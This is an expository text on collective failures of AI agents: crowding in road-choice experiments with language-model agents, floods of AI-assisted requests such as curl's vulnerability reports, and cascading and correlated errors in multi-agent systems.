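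These models did not reason about the game in words. In each round, a model received a list of recent demand figures and assigned probabilities to the next number. The program added up the probabilities of all numbers within capacity, which gave the model's estimate m of the chance that there would be room. The agent then made a request with probability

dm + (1 − d)(1 − m),

where d is the agent's disposition. An agent with d = 1 follows its model's forecast, and an agent with d = 0 does the opposite. Johnson compared five kinds of population:

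- identical agents that make requests at random with probability C/N
- identical agents that adjust their dispositions as they learn from results
- agents with different models and no learning
- agents with different models that learn
- agents with different models that learn and also form groups with others of similar disposition

When capacity was below about half the population, the random agents overloaded the resource least and the identical learners most. Agents using different models also overloaded it more than the random agents, whether or not they learned. When capacity was above about 60% of the population, the learners using different models almost never overloaded it. Group formation helped when capacity was scarce but hurt when it was plentiful. In a version with 15 agents, it lowered the overload rate by 11.9 percentage points at a capacity of six and raised it by 8.9 points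 at a capacity of ten.

Johnson explains this pattern by the size of the groups in which agents act. If all the members of a group act together and the groups act independently, the variance of demand is proportional to the sum of the squared group sizes. For a single group of seven, that sum is 49. Johnson's agents typically split into two opposing groups of three and one loner, which reduces the sum to 9 + 9 + 1 = 19. Smaller groups therefore limit the swings in demand. The two large groups also tend to make requests at different times, so overloads become rare once capacity is large enough for one group and the loner.

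Johnson's finding that diversity can worsen overload under scarcity rests on a narrow comparison. The best performers under scarcity were identical agents that flipped coins independently, with odds already matched to the capacity, while the diverse agents knew neither the capacity nor the number of competitors. Among agents that learn, diversity reduced overload even under scarcity, and the identical learners did worst of all. Johnson calculated the results for both identical populations mathematically and did not run copies of a real model. He recommends identical cheap software for seven electric cars that share two chargers, but his results support this only if the software randomises independently and at the right rate.

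He also reports that some individuals do very well while the system fails. At a capacity of one, agents in groups that followed their models' forecasts won 84% of rounds, although the resource was overloaded in 91.5% of them. The scoring rule is the same as in Mori and Johnson's games, so an agent also wins by holding back during an overload. Most of these wins must have come from holding back, which gave the agent no use of the resource.

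### One sentence of warning

Neither of these experiments varies the information that agents share while keeping everything else fixed. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, did so with two identical roads. If n of N commuters take a road, the trip takes 20 + 80n/N minutes. An even split gives everyone a trip of 60 minutes, and a road that everyone takes needs 100. If a share s of the commuters takes one road, the average travel time is

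s(20 + 80s) + (1 − s)(20 + 80(1 − s)) = 60 + 160(s − ½)².

The average therefore depends only on how far the split is from half.

In the main experiment, 50 agents ran on GPT-5.4 Mini with reasoning switched off. The program assigned roads at random on the first of 60 days, and each agent chose its own road after that. Each agent's prompt contained the rules, the agent's own road and travel time on the previous five days, a traffic broadcast, and an instruction to think about how the other drivers might react to the same information.

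The broadcast had four versions. The first gave no report, and the second gave both roads' travel times from the day before. The third was a tip that named the road that had been less crowded. The fourth added a sentence to the tip, warning that many drivers would probably see the advice and move to that road, so it might become congested. The researchers ran each version ten times. The table gives medians over the runs, except in the last column, which shows means.

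| Broadcast | Average travel time | Agents that changed road each day | Agents that took the previously emptier road |
|---|---|---|---|
| No report | 96 min | 99% | 96% |
| Travel times | 71 min | 66% | 69% |
| Tip | 64 min | 71% | 54% |
| Tip and warning | 95 min | 7% | 4% |

If each agent chose its road by an independent coin flip, the average trip would take 60.8 minutes, and the bare tip produced an average close to that. Adding one sentence of warning lengthened the average trip by about half an hour, because about 96% of the agents stayed on the same crowded road day after day. Without any report, almost all of the agents left the slow road each morning and recreated the jam on the other one. The average trip was about as long as with the warning, because both conditions put about 96% of the agents on one road.

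Each agent expected the others to move and stayed where it was, so nobody moved and the warning's prediction proved false. In one run that Ezaki and colleagues examined closely, 89% of the agents' stated reasons mentioned other drivers switching or crowding a road. These reasons may not reflect how the model reached its choices, but they fit the behaviour. The researchers continued all ten runs to day 100, and none left the crowded state. In groups of 20, the few agents that reached the emptier road almost always went back to the crowded one the next day.

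The researchers also changed the broadcast halfway through some runs. When travel times replaced the tip and warning, at least 96% of the agents chose the emptier road the next day and jammed it. The swings then shrank, and the average travel time fell to between 67 and 74 minutes. When the tip and warning replaced travel times, no agent took the emptier road the next day. The agents' choices therefore depended more on the current broadcast than on the state of the roads.

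### Why the crowded road is not an equilibrium

Suppose 47 agents are on one road and three are on the other. The crowded road takes 20 + 80 × 47/50 = 95.2 minutes. An agent that switches alone becomes the fourth on the other road, where the trip takes 20 + 80 × 4/50 = 26.4 minutes. It saves its user almost 69 minutes, so the crowded state is not a Nash equilibrium. With 25 agents on each road, switching alone raises an agent's travel time from 60 minutes to 61.6. The even split is both an equilibrium and the social optimum.

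An agent on the crowded road could therefore do better by switching alone, unlike agents on the crossing route in Braess's network, which already make their best available choice. A single agent with better judgement would save its user more than an hour. But if all 50 agents improved in the same way, they would all switch at once and crowd the other road, as they did when they received no report. To avoid this, about half the agents would have to respond differently from the rest.

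Ezaki and colleagues produced such a difference by giving the warning to only some of the agents and showing travel times to the others. In groups of 20, the average travel time was 71 minutes when no agent received the warning, 65 when five did, 69 when ten did, 80 when 15 did and 95 when all 20 did. About 70% of agents that see travel times choose the emptier road, compared with about 4% of agents that see the warning. If both kinds of agent choose at these rates when mixed, the roads balance when about 30% receive the warning.

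### Where the effect weakened

The crowded state did not always occur. The next table compares models under the bare tip and under the tip with the warning, using average travel times over five runs each. Ezaki and colleagues call a run frozen if the split is very uneven, at most 20% of agents change road each day, and the same road stays busier for at least ten days.

| Model and setting | Tip | Tip and warning | Frozen runs with warning |
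|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini, no reasoning | 65.2 min | 94.0 min | 5 of 5 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, low reasoning | 66.9 min | 70.0 min | 0 of 5 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, medium reasoning | 62.3 min | 74.7 min | 0 of 5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.3 min | 88.0 min | 0 of 5 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 78.1 min | 83.3 min | 0 of 5 |
| GPT-6 Luna, no reasoning | 67.8 min | 78.4 min | 0 of 5 |
| GPT-6 Luna, medium reasoning | 92.4 min | 89.5 min | 5 of 5 |

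Reasoning made GPT-5.4 Mini much less prone to crowding, though the warning still raised its travel times. But reasoning made the newer GPT-6 Luna do worse. With medium reasoning, its default, all five runs also froze under the bare tip. Its agents apparently came up with the warning themselves, since 88% of their stated reasons in one such run mentioned other drivers switching or crowding. More reasoning therefore does not reliably prevent the problem, and may create it where the bare tip would otherwise have worked.

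Only about a quarter of the Claude Haiku and Gemini Flash agents followed the bare tip. The warning reduced that share to 13% for both models, but it added only three to five minutes to the trip because their roads were already unbalanced. The researchers did not combine different models in one group. If Claude Haiku, Gemini Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini without reasoning each supplied a third of the agents and behaved as they did separately, only about 10% would take the emptier road, and the average trip would still last about 86 minutes. Mixing models helps only if they respond differently to the message.

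The wording of the warning also affected travel times. One paraphrase produced the same frozen state in GPT-5.4 Mini, while another gave an average of 83 minutes and no frozen runs. A more forceful warning raised the average to almost 100 minutes. Adding the previous day's travel times to the original warning lowered that warning's average only to 86 minutes, although every agent could then see how much faster the other road had been. Adding the same figures to the bare tip raised the average from 64 minutes to 80 because too many agents followed the tip.

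### People on the same roads

Ezaki and colleagues also recruited 240 people to play the game in twelve groups of 20 for 40 rounds, with larger bonuses for shorter travel times. Six groups saw the previous day's travel times and averaged 62.0 minutes. The other six saw the tip and warning and averaged 61.8. Groups of this size would average 62.0 if each player chose by an independent coin flip. Groups of 20 GPT-5.4 Mini agents averaged 73 minutes when shown the travel times and 96 when shown the tip and warning.

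People kept the roads balanced even though their individual choices were far from random. Some took the recommended road most of the time and others mostly avoided it, and these habits persisted from the first half of the game to the second. The two tendencies roughly cancelled out, with 51% of choices following the recommendation. The GPT agents differed from one another little more than identical agents choosing at random would. The greater variety among people is a plausible reason for their success, and it matches the lasting differences that Kets describes, but the experiment did not test this explanation separately. The comparison is also inexact because only the agents were instructed to anticipate other drivers' reactions.

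Another 240 people then shared the roads with GPT-5.4 Mini agents in 24 groups of 20 players, and every group received the tip and warning. The people knew that some players were AI systems but not how many.

| Agents in the group | People's average time | Agents' average time | Group average | People who took the recommended road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 20 | 61.3 min | 61.2 min | 61.3 min | 65% |
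| 10 of 20 | 57.2 min | 66.5 min | 61.9 min | 83% |
| 15 of 20 | 43.5 min | 80.2 min | 71.0 min | 91% |

The agents almost never took the recommended road, so people increasingly took it instead. With five agents in the group, people could fully offset the agents' behaviour, and everyone had about the same travel time. With 15 agents, the five people were too few to do this. If all the agents take one road and all the people take the other, the agents need 80 minutes and the people 40, which gives a group average of 70. The actual average was 71, so people had reduced the group's delay almost as far as the agents' choices allowed. They did this without an accurate idea of how many players were AI systems, guessing between 63% and 69% on average even when the true figure was 25%.

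The group average makes it easy to overlook how unequally the burden was shared. A group with 15 agents did far better than one made up only of agents, but every agent in the mixed groups averaged at least 60 minutes, while just over half of the people averaged less. If the same happened with real services, customers who let an agent choose for them would wait longer than people who chose for themselves. Ezaki and colleagues present this as a possibility to test, because the agents in their game had no customers.

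The evidence for the effect of group composition also has a statistical weakness. The 24 groups formed eight sets, each with one group of every composition. In all eight sets, the roads were less balanced with 15 agents than with five. If the sets are independent, the probability of a result this consistent without a real effect is 1 in 256. But the researchers recruited participants for several sets at the same time. When they allowed for this, the probability rose to 1 in 16 or 1 in 4, depending on which sets they treated as linked. Those are the lowest values possible with so few independent units, so the consistent direction of the results is more informative than the significance test.

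## How cheap requests overload the people and services that receive them

The road experiments had a fixed number of commuters, so even the worst choices could put only 50 cars on one road. Requests have no such limit. When it takes very little effort to have an agent write to a contractor, an employer or a software project, a user can have it contact many of them at once. The people who receive these requests then have more to answer and no more time to do it.

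### How a flood builds up

Suppose a contractor sets aside eight hours (480 minutes) a week for enquiries. Each one takes him two minutes to read and another 20 to answer. If 20 customers write in a week, he reads and answers them all in 440 minutes.

The customers then get agents, and each agent writes to five contractors instead of one. If every contractor in town is in the same position, each now receives 100 enquiries. A contractor spends 200 minutes reading them and has time for 14 answers, so the response rate falls from 100% to 14%. A customer's five messages bring 0.7 answers on average, fewer than a single message used to bring. If all the agents respond by sending ten messages each, the contractor spends 400 minutes reading and answers four enquiries out of 200, or 2%. Ten messages now bring 0.2 answers on average. At 240 enquiries, reading takes up all eight hours and nobody gets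 an answer.

Let r be the chance that a message gets an answer, v the value of an answer to the customer, and c the cost of sending a message. Another message is worth sending as long as rv is greater than c. If an answer is worth $20 and writing a message by hand takes $5 worth of a customer's time, customers stop writing once the response rate falls below 25%. If an agent can send the message for one cent, sending is still worthwhile until the rate falls below 0.05%. As with the duplicate requests in the rate-limited queue, the senders are in a congestion trap because an agent that cuts back alone only hurts its own user.

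The contractor has options that the customers lack. He can read and answer the first 21 enquiries and delete the rest, which returns the number of answers to its earlier level. But the customer whose job suits him best then has no better chance of an answer than anyone else. He can also charge for enquiries or close his inbox for a while.

### The information in a costly request

When a request takes effort, the recipient also learns something about the sender. Suppose 100 people see a job advertisement, and ten of them suit the job well. A tailored letter takes two hours to write. The ten would spend up to five hours on an application because they have a good chance, while the other 90 would spend at most one. Only the ten apply, so every letter the employer reads comes from a good candidate. If software cuts the writing time to five minutes, all 100 apply, and ten letters picked at random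 will include, on average, one from a good candidate. The employer can then no longer infer that someone suits the job from the fact that they applied, even if every letter is honest and well written.

Economists call such an effort a costly signal. It works only if it takes more time than one group will spend and less than the other will, here between one and five hours. It also shuts out good candidates who cannot spare two hours. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, apply the same reasoning to direct messages, offers to buy and posts on social media. They expect platforms to bring back a cost, for example by charging for each post.

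### A simulated marketplace

Strange Loop Canon's *The Tragedy of the Agentic Commons*, a 2026 newsletter essay, simulates a market in which customers look for contractors. Each customer gives different weights to six attributes of a contractor, and the weights add up to 1. The value of a match is the weighted sum of the contractor's attributes, minus the cost of searching. A match forms only if its true value is high enough for both sides.

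The essay's first results favour agents. Customers described what they wanted either on a standard form or in free text that software interpreted. Free text interpreted by AI led to better matches, mostly because the language model extracted more information from it than a program with fixed rules did. Follow-up questions added little.

The researchers then increased the number of customers whose agents wrote to providers individually. When all customers' agents did this, providers received five times as many requests, the response rate fell from 48% to 2%, and net welfare fell by 88%.

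Dilution alone cannot explain that response rate. If providers had answered the same number of requests as before, a fivefold increase in volume would have lowered the rate from 48% to 9.6%. A rate of 2% means they answered about four fifths fewer requests in total, assuming both figures start from the same baseline. The extra requests therefore also reduced the providers' ability to answer, as happens to a contractor who spends his time reading them. The size of this effect depends on inbox capacity, which the essay does not include.

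The essay also assumes that this capacity stays limited even though the providers have agents too, on the grounds that replies require computing power. If replying took a provider's agent no more computing power than asking takes a customer's agent, the inbox would not be the bottleneck. Contractors would still have limited hours for the work itself, but customers would find out quickly who was available.

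When the researchers introduced money and an exchange, the market recovered most of the lost welfare. A price lets an agent show how strongly its user wants a particular provider, and it reduces the number of messages. If 1,000 customers each write to 1,000 providers, they send a million messages, but if they can compare prices on an exchange, the number of messages needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of participants. The essay does not give the price level.

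Strange Loop Canon concludes that prices are essential for solving the congestion, but its simulation supports only the weaker claim that prices can solve it. In the essay's smaller market, the platform could also draw up a shortlist and arrange matches centrally. This took fewer messages than individual searching and worked better when each message took up enough attention. The essay does not compare prices with central matching at full adoption, or with a limit on the number of messages per customer.

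### The gains that economists expect

A chapter by Shahidi and colleagues for the National Bureau of Economic Research, an American research organisation, starts from the economist Ronald Coase's idea that the cost of using markets shapes how people organise economic activity. These transaction costs include the effort of finding prices, negotiating, writing contracts and checking that others keep to them. Agents may be able to do much of this work cheaply.

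Shahidi and colleagues expect several benefits. Agents could compare far more offers than a person has time to read. They could choose phone contracts that fit how much their users call, and firms would then lose the profit they now make from customers' mistakes. Producers would learn more about what people want. People could also attempt tasks that are not worth the trouble today, such as collecting a dozen quotes for a small repair.

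Some of these gains do not require a flood of messages. In deferred acceptance, a matching procedure that David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published in 1962, applicants and employers rank each other and submit their rankings to a program. The program proposes each applicant to their first choice. It provisionally accepts the applicants each employer ranks highest, up to the number the employer has room for, and rejects the others. It then proposes the rejected applicants to their next choices, and repeats this until no more proposals are possible. The result is stable, which means that no applicant and employer would both prefer each other to their matches. The program handles all the proposals, so nobody has to read them.

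People find it hard to rank hundreds of options. Strange Loop Canon describes an experiment by Manning, Rusak and Horton in which people ranked between 10 and 100 jobs. Their choices became less consistent as the list grew, while a language model that worked from a short description of their tastes did better with long lists. The essay also cites Annie Liang's theoretical result that, if personality has enough dimensions, meeting two people in person gives a better match than searching through any number of imperfect AI representations.

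Shahidi and colleagues also expect congestion, and their main example is the cover letter. If tailoring a letter takes no effort, employers receive more applications, spend more on screening and find it harder to choose well. Shahidi and colleagues leave the net effect on welfare as an empirical question.

### Job applications

Many employers reported receiving several times more job applications than in earlier years, according to a June 2025 *New York Times* article cited in the September 2025 draft of Shahidi and colleagues' chapter. The draft attributes the congestion to applying having become easier. The employers' reports do not establish how much of the increase came from AI, since a weak job market or simpler application forms would also raise the numbers.

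They also do not distinguish between a person who chooses a job, asks a chatbot to write the letter and sends it themselves, and an agent that searches for vacancies and applies without further instructions. The agent decides how many applications to send only in the second case. Shahidi and colleagues describe agents that apply for jobs on their own as an easily imagined next step, so the flood of applications in 2025 mainly concerns people's use of AI tools.

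Applicants have good reason to use these tools. The chapter cites a 2025 study by Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton in which algorithmic help with writing significantly increased hiring. If part of that gain comes from looking better than applicants without help, that part will shrink as more people use the tools. But anyone who then stopped would be at a disadvantage, because an unaided letter would look worse than the rest.

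Employers can also automate their side. In a field experiment by Jabarian and Henkel, job seekers had better outcomes when an AI system interviewed them than when a person did. An employer that can interview every applicant cheaply relies less on the letter as a signal. An interview also takes the applicant's time, which restores some of the effort that kept unsuitable candidates from applying, unless an agent can attend in the applicant's place.

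### Vulnerability reports to curl

The most detailed record of a flood of requests comes from curl, a free program and software library for transferring data over the internet. Its founder and lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, estimates it has thirty billion installations. Volunteers and a few paid developers maintain it, and a security team of seven examined reports of possible security flaws.

From April 2019, curl offered rewards for vulnerability reports through HackerOne, a platform that handles them for software projects. By October 2024 it had received 477 reports and confirmed 15.4% of them as vulnerabilities. Almost two thirds described no flaw, but most of these were so obviously bad that they took only a few minutes to reject. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, already warned that long, polished reports with false claims were much harder to deal with. A language model can produce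 such reports with little effort, so maintainers can no longer use the quality of the writing to decide which reports deserve their time.

In early July 2025, curl was receiving about two security reports a week, and only about 5% of that year's submissions had proved genuine. Three or four people spent between half an hour and three hours each on every report. Even at the low end, that is 1.5 hours of work per report, or about 30 hours per real vulnerability. Some team members had only three hours a week for curl.

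The curl project stopped paying rewards at the end of January 2026. This lowered v, the value of a successful report to the sender, rather than raising c, the cost of sending one. Stenberg explained in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* that he rejected an entry fee because international payments and refunds would create more work, and because a fee would also deter people who had found real flaws. The simulated marketplace includes neither problem.

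Reports became less frequent at first, though Stenberg cautioned in *[Daniel's week] February 12, 2026* that this might be temporary. When curl ended its rewards, it also moved its intake from HackerOne to GitHub, a site for sharing code. Stenberg called that move a mistake in *curl security moves again* (2026), and on 1 March curl returned to HackerOne without rewards. According to his *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), reports were arriving by April at about twice the 2025 rate, but 15 to 16% of them were confirmed vulnerabilities. Almost all showed signs of AI use. The AI tools were improving while curl changed its rules, so the recovery in quality may not be due to ending the rewards. Ending them was also not enough to keep the number of reports down.

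### When the requests are worth answering

Better reports did not reduce the maintainers' workload, because a genuine flaw takes more work than a false claim. Someone has to reproduce it, judge how serious it is, write a fix and publish an explanation. On 14 May 2026, curl received 18 reports within 24 hours. Stenberg's *[Daniel's week] May 18, 2026* compared that to two months' worth of reports two years earlier. Later that month, in *The pressure* (2026), Stenberg put the average at more than one a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. He was spending almost all his working days on the reports, and his wife had raised concerns about his hours for the first time.

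Some of the work is duplicated because many reporters run similar tools on the same code and find the same flaws, just as agents that reason alike crowd onto the same road. When curl announces a fix, many reporters also ask their models to look for similar mistakes in nearby code.

The curl project stopped accepting vulnerability reports from 1 July to 3 August. In *What the bliss taught us*, Stenberg (2026) describes immediate relief among the maintainers, who returned to improving the software. One person sent a report to Stenberg's private address anyway, and he ignored it. He knew of no harm from the pause but acknowledged that attackers might have benefited without anyone noticing. Other security teams he belonged to saw little slowdown in July, so the pause protected curl's maintainers without reducing the load elsewhere. Companies that rely on curl could have bought support contracts,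 which remained in force during the pause, but no new customers did.

A pause also delays useful warnings. On 15 September a researcher at the AI company Anthropic reported a flaw in curl that could, under difficult conditions, let a malicious server run its own code on a user's machine. The curl team rated it "high", the second most serious of its four levels, and released the next version two weeks early. If the report had arrived at the start of July, the pause would have delayed it by a month.

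From 26 October, the project required people to report less serious vulnerabilities in public. More than 90% of submissions in recent years were of this kind. In his posts on security, including *Scrutinize our assessments*, Stenberg acknowledges that the change does not reduce the work on each report and gives attackers slightly more time to exploit a flaw. He hopes that outsiders will share the work. The project could not ignore minor vulnerabilities, because someone else could register them through the appeals process of the international system for cataloguing vulnerabilities.

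Most of these reports came from people who used AI tools and chose to submit the results. Reporters rarely mention using AI, so Stenberg infers it from the wording and from detailed duplicates. Two cases involved scanning tools more directly. In October 2025 the team finished checking 809 possible problems that the tools ZeroPath and Aisle had generated, as Stenberg noted in *[Daniel's week] October 17, 2025*. A year later curl enrolled in a scanning service run by Anthropic, which sent 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one automated email on 5 November 2026. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg reports how the team classified them.

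| Reports | Who produced them | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 477 reports, April 2019 to October 2024 | People, some with scanners or AI | 15% vulnerabilities, 19% other bugs |
| Reports in the first half of 2025 | People; about 20% of submissions were worthless AI-written text | About 5% vulnerabilities |
| Reports in spring 2026 | People, almost all with AI | 15–16% vulnerabilities |
| 809 possible problems, 2025 | ZeroPath and Aisle, whose developers worked with curl | About 15% confirmed and fixed |
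| 45 claims, November 2026 | Anthropic's scanner, at curl's request | 11% vulnerabilities, 80% other bugs |

Most findings in the November batch described real problems but exaggerated their importance. The project had also raised its standard for what counts as a vulnerability, which makes the 11% lower relative to earlier periods. Because curl had asked for the scan, Stenberg could file the findings over several days to spare the team. He could also threaten to leave the service if it kept sending trivial findings, which he could not do with hundreds of unconnected reporters.

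The flood of reports has exhausted curl's maintainers, but it has also made curl safer. By November 2026 the project had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities that year, compared with about twelve a year around 2024. Users receive most of the benefit, while a small team does most of the extra work. Maintainers of more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg in an informal online poll that they saw the same trend. Such polls attract answers from those affected, so they cannot measure how common the trend is.

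### Crawlers and other automated visitors

Websites face a similar problem with crawlers, programs that fetch pages automatically. Answering a crawler's request takes computing power rather than a person's attention. Sites do not normally charge visitors for each page, because one request costs the site very little. Shahidi and colleagues expect traffic to surge as agents browse for their users, and website owners would have to pay for it. They give no traffic measurements to support this forecast.

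Some of this traffic comes from companies that collect text and images to train models, and some from agents that look something up for a user. No person reads the page in either case, so the site may also lose advertising income.

Website owners have responded with technical rules, stricter terms of service and lawsuits. In 2025 Cloudflare, a company that manages traffic for websites, introduced "pay-per-crawl", which lets owners charge automated visitors. Like a toll, it follows the principle that those who impose a cost on others should pay for it. Shahidi and colleagues suggest separate entrances for agents, with logins, limits on requests and prices that software can read. An agent that imitates a human visitor can avoid both the charge and the limit, so these measures work only if the site can recognise agents.

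## How one agent's failure reaches the agents that depend on it

A service that receives more requests than it can answer may stop working, and the agents that rely on it may then fail too. An agent's failure can spread through a wrong output, its absence, or the work it leaves to others. Suppose one region of a chain of shops has a stock agent that counts goods and several purchasing agents that order from those counts. If the stock agent reports 40 boxes when there are 400, the purchasing agents order goods nobody needs. If it goes offline, they cannot order at all. If other regions' stock agents take over its work, they may fall behind on their own counts or break down as well.

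Each of these needs a different defence. A purchasing agent can catch a wrong count by comparing it with last week's sales, but this check doesn't help when the stock agent is offline. A backup copy of the records would help then, but it wouldn't give agents the spare capacity to take over another agent's work.

### How far a failure spreads

The simplest model of a cascade is a branching process. Each failure causes R further failures on average, each of those causes another R, and so on. The average total, including the first failure, is 1 + R + R² + …. When R is below 1, this sum equals 1/(1 − R), which is 2 at R = 0.5, 10 at R = 0.9 and 100 at R = 0.99. When R is above 1, a cascade can grow until no agents are left to fail, though it may die out early by chance. If R is 1.5 and the number of further failures each failure causes follows a Poisson distribution, about 42% of cascades die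 out.

When every agent has the same number of dependents, R is that number times the probability that each dependent fails as a result. With five dependents and a probability of 18%, R is 0.9 and a failure affects ten agents on average. If every agent checks its inputs and catches half of the errors, R falls to 0.45 and the average number of agents affected falls to 1.8.

Most of the benefit of checking goes to agents further along, so principals who consider only their own gain will check less than would be best for the group.

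The risk of a cascade depends on how dependents are distributed among agents, as well as on their average number. *Cascading Failures in Interdependent Systems* (La, 2017) shows that, among systems with the same average, widespread failure after a random fault is less likely when the number of dependents varies more from agent to agent. If a failed agent always brings down all its dependents and every agent has two, the cascade never dies out. If half the agents have four dependents and half have none, the average is still two, but about 54% of cascades die out, largely because half of all random faults hit an agent that nobody depends on. The advantage disappears if the fault starts at an agent with many dependents.

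### Thresholds and mutual dependence

An agent with several sources may survive the loss of one. In a 2002 model by the sociologist Duncan Watts, an agent fails once the share of its neighbours that have failed reaches a threshold. If the threshold is one quarter, one failed neighbour is enough to make an agent fail if it has four or fewer neighbours, but not if it has five or more.

Extra links give a failure more paths to spread along, but they also make each agent less dependent on any one neighbour. Large cascades are impossible in a very sparse network, because the paths are too short, and in a very dense one, because nearly every agent can withstand the first failure. Just below the density at which they become impossible, large cascades are rare but can take down almost the whole network, so a long record without one is poor evidence that the network is safe.

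In 2010, Sergey Buldyrev and colleagues modelled two networks that depend on each other. Each node in one network, such as a power station, is paired with a node in the other, such as a communications hub. A node works only if its partner works and it belongs to the largest connected cluster of its own network. When some power stations fail, others lose their connection to the largest cluster and fail too. The hubs paired with all these stations then fail, which cuts off other hubs, and the power stations paired with those hubs fail in turn.

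Suppose that both networks have links placed at random, with k links per node on average. Let p be the share of nodes in the first network that survive the initial damage, and P the share that still works when the cascade ends. Then

P = p(1 − e<sup>−kP</sup>)².

In the equation for a single network, the bracket is not squared. With k = 4, a single network's large working cluster shrinks gradually as nodes fail and disappears when 75% of them are gone. Two interdependent networks collapse much earlier and abruptly. If 38% of the nodes in the first network fail initially, about 37% of that network's nodes still work after the cascade, but if 39% fail, none do.

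La cites the 2003 blackout in Italy as an example of this feedback. A fault in the power grid disrupted the communications network that power stations used to coordinate, which made the grid harder to control and spread the blackout. Because researchers cannot switch off real infrastructure to test the theory, Gross, Bonamassa and Havlin (2023), in *Dynamics of cascades in spatial interdependent networks*, describe a laboratory substitute: two superconducting networks separated by a layer that conducts heat but not electricity. Each network alone lost its superconductivity gradually as it warmed, but when heat could pass between them, both lost it abruptly at the same temperature. In the theory, the collapse is also gradual if nodes depend only on nearby partners, because the damage stays local.

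Software agents would form a similar loop if they couldn't work without a login service that relied on them for repairs. But these models treat a node as either working or failed. A language-model agent that loses a source may guess the missing figure and carry on, so missing data becomes a wrong output.

### Work that moves to other agents

Suppose ten agents share a workload equally and each runs at 92% of its capacity. If one fails, the other nine must each run at 102%. If an overloaded agent also fails, all ten are soon down. Linking this group to a second group of ten would prevent the collapse, because the 19 remaining agents could absorb the failed agent's work. The table shows what happens after one failure at different loads.

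| Load before the failure | Two separate groups of ten | One group of twenty |
|---|---|---|
| 88% | Load rises to 98%, no further failures | Load rises to 93%, no further failures |
| 92% | Load rises to 102%, ten agents fail | Load rises to 97%, no further failures |
| 96% | Load rises to 107%, ten agents fail | Load rises to 101%, twenty agents fail |

Brummitt, D'Souza and Leicht (2011), in *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks*, found a similar trade-off in a model of power grids. They dropped units of load at random on the nodes of two networks. A node that exceeded its capacity passed one unit to each neighbour, which could overload the neighbours in turn. When the share of nodes with a link to the other network rose from 0.05% to 7.5%, the chance that a cascade would bring down more than half of a network fell by 70%, but it rose again with still more links. The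 extra links brought in more load from the other network and also increased the total load that the system could hold, which fed larger cascades.

The best number of links for one network is not the best for the whole system. Adding links between networks to limit the large cascades within each one makes even larger cascades possible across the system, and causes more small cascades than the networks would have in isolation. If two networks differ in load or capacity, the best number of links is different for each, so only one of them can have its best number.

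### Faults that agents share

Many agents can also fail together without any failure spreading between them. Suppose ten agents answer the same question and each is wrong 5% of the time. If their errors are independent, a majority of at least six is wrong about three times in a million. If all the errors come from one shared fault, such as a false figure in a common database, all ten are wrong 5% of the time. Even a shared fault that makes all ten wrong only 1% of the time causes far more majority errors than independent mistakes do. The majority is then wrong in at least 1% of cases, however rare the agents' other errors are.

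Cutting the links between agents helps distinguish an error that spreads from a shared fault. Without the links, a spreading error stays with the agent that made it, while a shared fault still affects all of them. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, describe both as risks even when one organisation controls every agent. They call the joint failure of agents built on similar models "monoculture collapse". The two kinds of failure can also reinforce each other, because an agent with the same misconception as the sender is unlikely to notice the sender's error, which raises R.

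Language models from different companies share many misconceptions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both were wrong. Among 71 models on questions with four options, the average was 60%, compared with 33% if they had picked a wrong option at random. Among 349 models on questions that mostly had ten options, it was 42%, compared with 13%. Models agreed more often if they came from the same company or had the same architecture. More accurate models also agreed more often, even when their companies and architectures were different.

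Random picking is a low baseline for agreement, because some wrong options are more tempting than others and people would also agree on them more often than chance. The figures also leave out how often two models are wrong on the same question, which matters just as much for a group that votes. Still, the figures suggest that buying models from several companies gives less protection than one might expect from the number of companies, and that better models may not make the remaining errors more diverse.

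*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) measured how shared errors affect voting. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. If the 15 models had made independent errors and each had been right only 70% of the time, the majority would have been right on about 95%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but the majority vote did not always select it.

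When firms screen applicants with models that make similar judgements, the same people can also be rejected everywhere. Kim, Garg and colleagues simulated firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants as ranked by a randomly chosen language model. With 20 firms, around 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if the firms had ranked applicants at random. Shared errors explain only part of this, because the firms advertised the same job. Twenty perfectly accurate models would have picked the same quarter of applicants and left the other 75% without an interview.

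### Shared and local errors in one experiment

In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) built six arrangements of language-model agents, including a chain, a vote, a debate and a mesh in which agents exchange messages freely. Three Qwen models answered questions that require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles. To compare shared and local errors in the same systems, they put a factual error either into the task description that the agents shared or into one agent's input.

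The shared error lowered accuracy by an average of 16 to 27 percentage points across the six arrangements, depending on the model. The error at one agent lowered it by only about 2 to 4 points. In that case, the other agents still had the correct information, so they could outvote or correct the misled one.

The largest model was the most accurate in every arrangement before the errors, but a shared error still lowered the accuracy of its multi-agent systems by 21 to 33 points. The drop also depended on how the agents were arranged. The older 14-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 38% to 8% in the mesh, but only from 34% to 28% when agents revised their work after feedback.

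Yu and colleagues also tested whether measurements of single agents can predict how errors spread through the whole system. They measured how much an error in each agent's input changed its output, multiplied these effects along each path through the system, and added up the results. The predicted ranking of conditions by how strongly errors spread had a correlation of 0.84 with the measured ranking, where 1 would be a perfect match. A model fitted directly to the system's inputs and outputs reached 0.47. Testing agents one by one can therefore reveal much about a cascade if the tester also knows how the agents are connected.

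### How the arrangement of agents affects the spread

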